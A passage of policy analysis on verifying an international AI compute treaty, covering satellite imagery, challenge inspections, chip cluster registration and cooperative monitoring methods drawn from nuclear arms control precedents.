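In both cases the United States relied first on secret photographs. Publishing such a photograph can reveal the satellite's capabilities. Morić and Korda recount that after Trump posted the image of the Iranian launch site in 2019, outside analysts used its angle and shadows to identify the satellite that had probably taken it. A similar concern may explain why Washington published no evidence for its claim about DeepSeek's chips.

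Morić and Korda argue that states could use commercial satellite images to accuse a violator publicly without exposing their own satellites. In April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly published a photograph of the Krasnoyarsk radar from a Swedish company, Space Media Network, which appeared to confirm the American charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). In 2021 several teams outside government found hundreds of new missile silos in northern China within two months. For compute, such images would reveal a large undeclared building but not the type of chip inside it. They would be especially useful in a Senate debate.

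A private commission lets a government ask about a building without publishing a picture. SALT II required the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss ambiguous situations and cases of unintended interference. The two sides also had to update agreed figures on their weapons there, which gave each side numbers to check. The commission couldn't force an honest answer, as the space-tracking story showed, and naming a site there could still expose an intelligence source.

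MIRI's draft goes further by allowing challenge inspections. A party with credible information could request one, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. Each country would face at most 20 a year. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, a challenge inspection instead goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it, although no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

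The draft's second weakness is a clause that requires its technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Governments could give the body intelligence, and it would have to protect state secrets, but an American tip about a hidden cluster in China would still go to Beijing. Agencies would probably hold back their best evidence, and a whistleblower might too. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is a better precedent, because member states have given it intelligence about countries such as Iran and North Korea.

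Challenge inspections without a veto would help Washington more than Beijing in finding sites, because China is the more closed country. Beijing could still use them to see inside American data centers, where public records reveal little about the work done there.

### Gathering the chips in declared places

The draft's most ambitious rule would change what monitors have to look for by requiring each country to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centers could stay where they are. Governments would register the type, number and location of the chips, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction.

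A treaty could require all large clusters to be in known places. A monitor who found one elsewhere would then have evidence of a violation without needing to know what it was computing. Similarly, the location of the Krasnoyarsk radar should have been enough to establish a violation. START I used a similar idea when it barred countries from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, where satellites could easily confuse them with space rockets.

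An appendix to the draft sets a slower schedule for smaller clusters. The deadlines roughly match the time that each size would need to break the draft's limit of 10^24 operations:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the limit | Deadline for registration | Satellites' use in checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
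| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

These times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, so they are about a third as long as the earlier calculations in this reference would give. The schedule contradicts the 120-day rule in the treaty text because it gives clusters of 16 to 100 chips up to two years. It also depends on police powers, sales records and inspections for everything that satellites can't see. A government that relied only on its own monitoring would have no good check on the lower rows.

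A register of large sites would narrow the gap in what the two countries know about each other, because Washington would learn a lot from a Chinese list, while Beijing could already compile much of the American one. Registering small clusters could create new suspicion, because if both countries made honest mistakes at the same rate, far more American than Chinese computing power would be left off the register.

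Chips abroad need a separate rule. The draft makes each country responsible for clusters within its jurisdiction, so Thailand, if it joined, would have to register a Thai data center full of American-owned chips. SALT II barred each party from getting around the treaty "through any other state or states". A compute agreement could similarly require each party to declare the chips its companies own or rent overseas. China would gain more from this than the United States, which can already ask its allies and American chip companies for this information.

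### Helping the other side's satellites

Morić and Korda propose "cooperative technical means", in which nuclear powers would actively help each other with remote monitoring as well as leaving satellites alone. A monitoring country would name a missile silo and a time window, and the host would open the silo door while a satellite passed over. Mobile launchers and bombers could carry codes that satellites can read.

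They accept that this would be less reliable at first than inspections. Satellites couldn't tell a real warhead from a decoy, and a host might put an inflatable object in an empty silo. They expect large violations to remain detectable, and some evidence supports this. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, in 2023. In January 2025, nearly two years later, the State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But American analysts had more than a decade of data exchanges and earlier inspections to build on, and no such baseline exists for AI chips.

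Opening a data center's roof would reveal racks but not the chips inside them. A shutdown test would be a more useful equivalent of opening a missile silo's door. The monitoring country would choose a hall and a clear night, and the operator would switch the hall off for a few hours while a thermal satellite recorded its cooling equipment. If the equipment stayed hot, it might also be cooling something undeclared. The test would be expensive for an operator with paying customers, and it wouldn't identify the chips.

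Another of Morić and Korda's ideas fits computing better. They suggest covering the roads around warhead stores with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, so that trucks would leave traces. A radar satellite can detect slight disturbances, including vehicle tracks, by comparing two images of the same ground. This would be of little use at a busy data center, but it could help monitor a warehouse of chips that a country had agreed to take out of service. If equal caps forced the United States to retire most of its chips, China could use this method to check that nobody was quietly taking them back, once it had confirmed what was in the warehouse.

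No two governments have adopted such a system. New START expired in February 2026, and talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). Morić and Korda think mutual disclosure matters especially to the United States, which has no comparable insight into the Russian and Chinese nuclear programs. China has traditionally rejected nuclear arms control, seeing it as a way for the superpowers to restrain its growth, but Morić and Korda expect it to become more willing to talk as its arsenal catches up. China is still far behind in computing power, so it may also see rules that open its data centers to American satellites as a way to restrain its growth, unless it gets comparable information about American chips.
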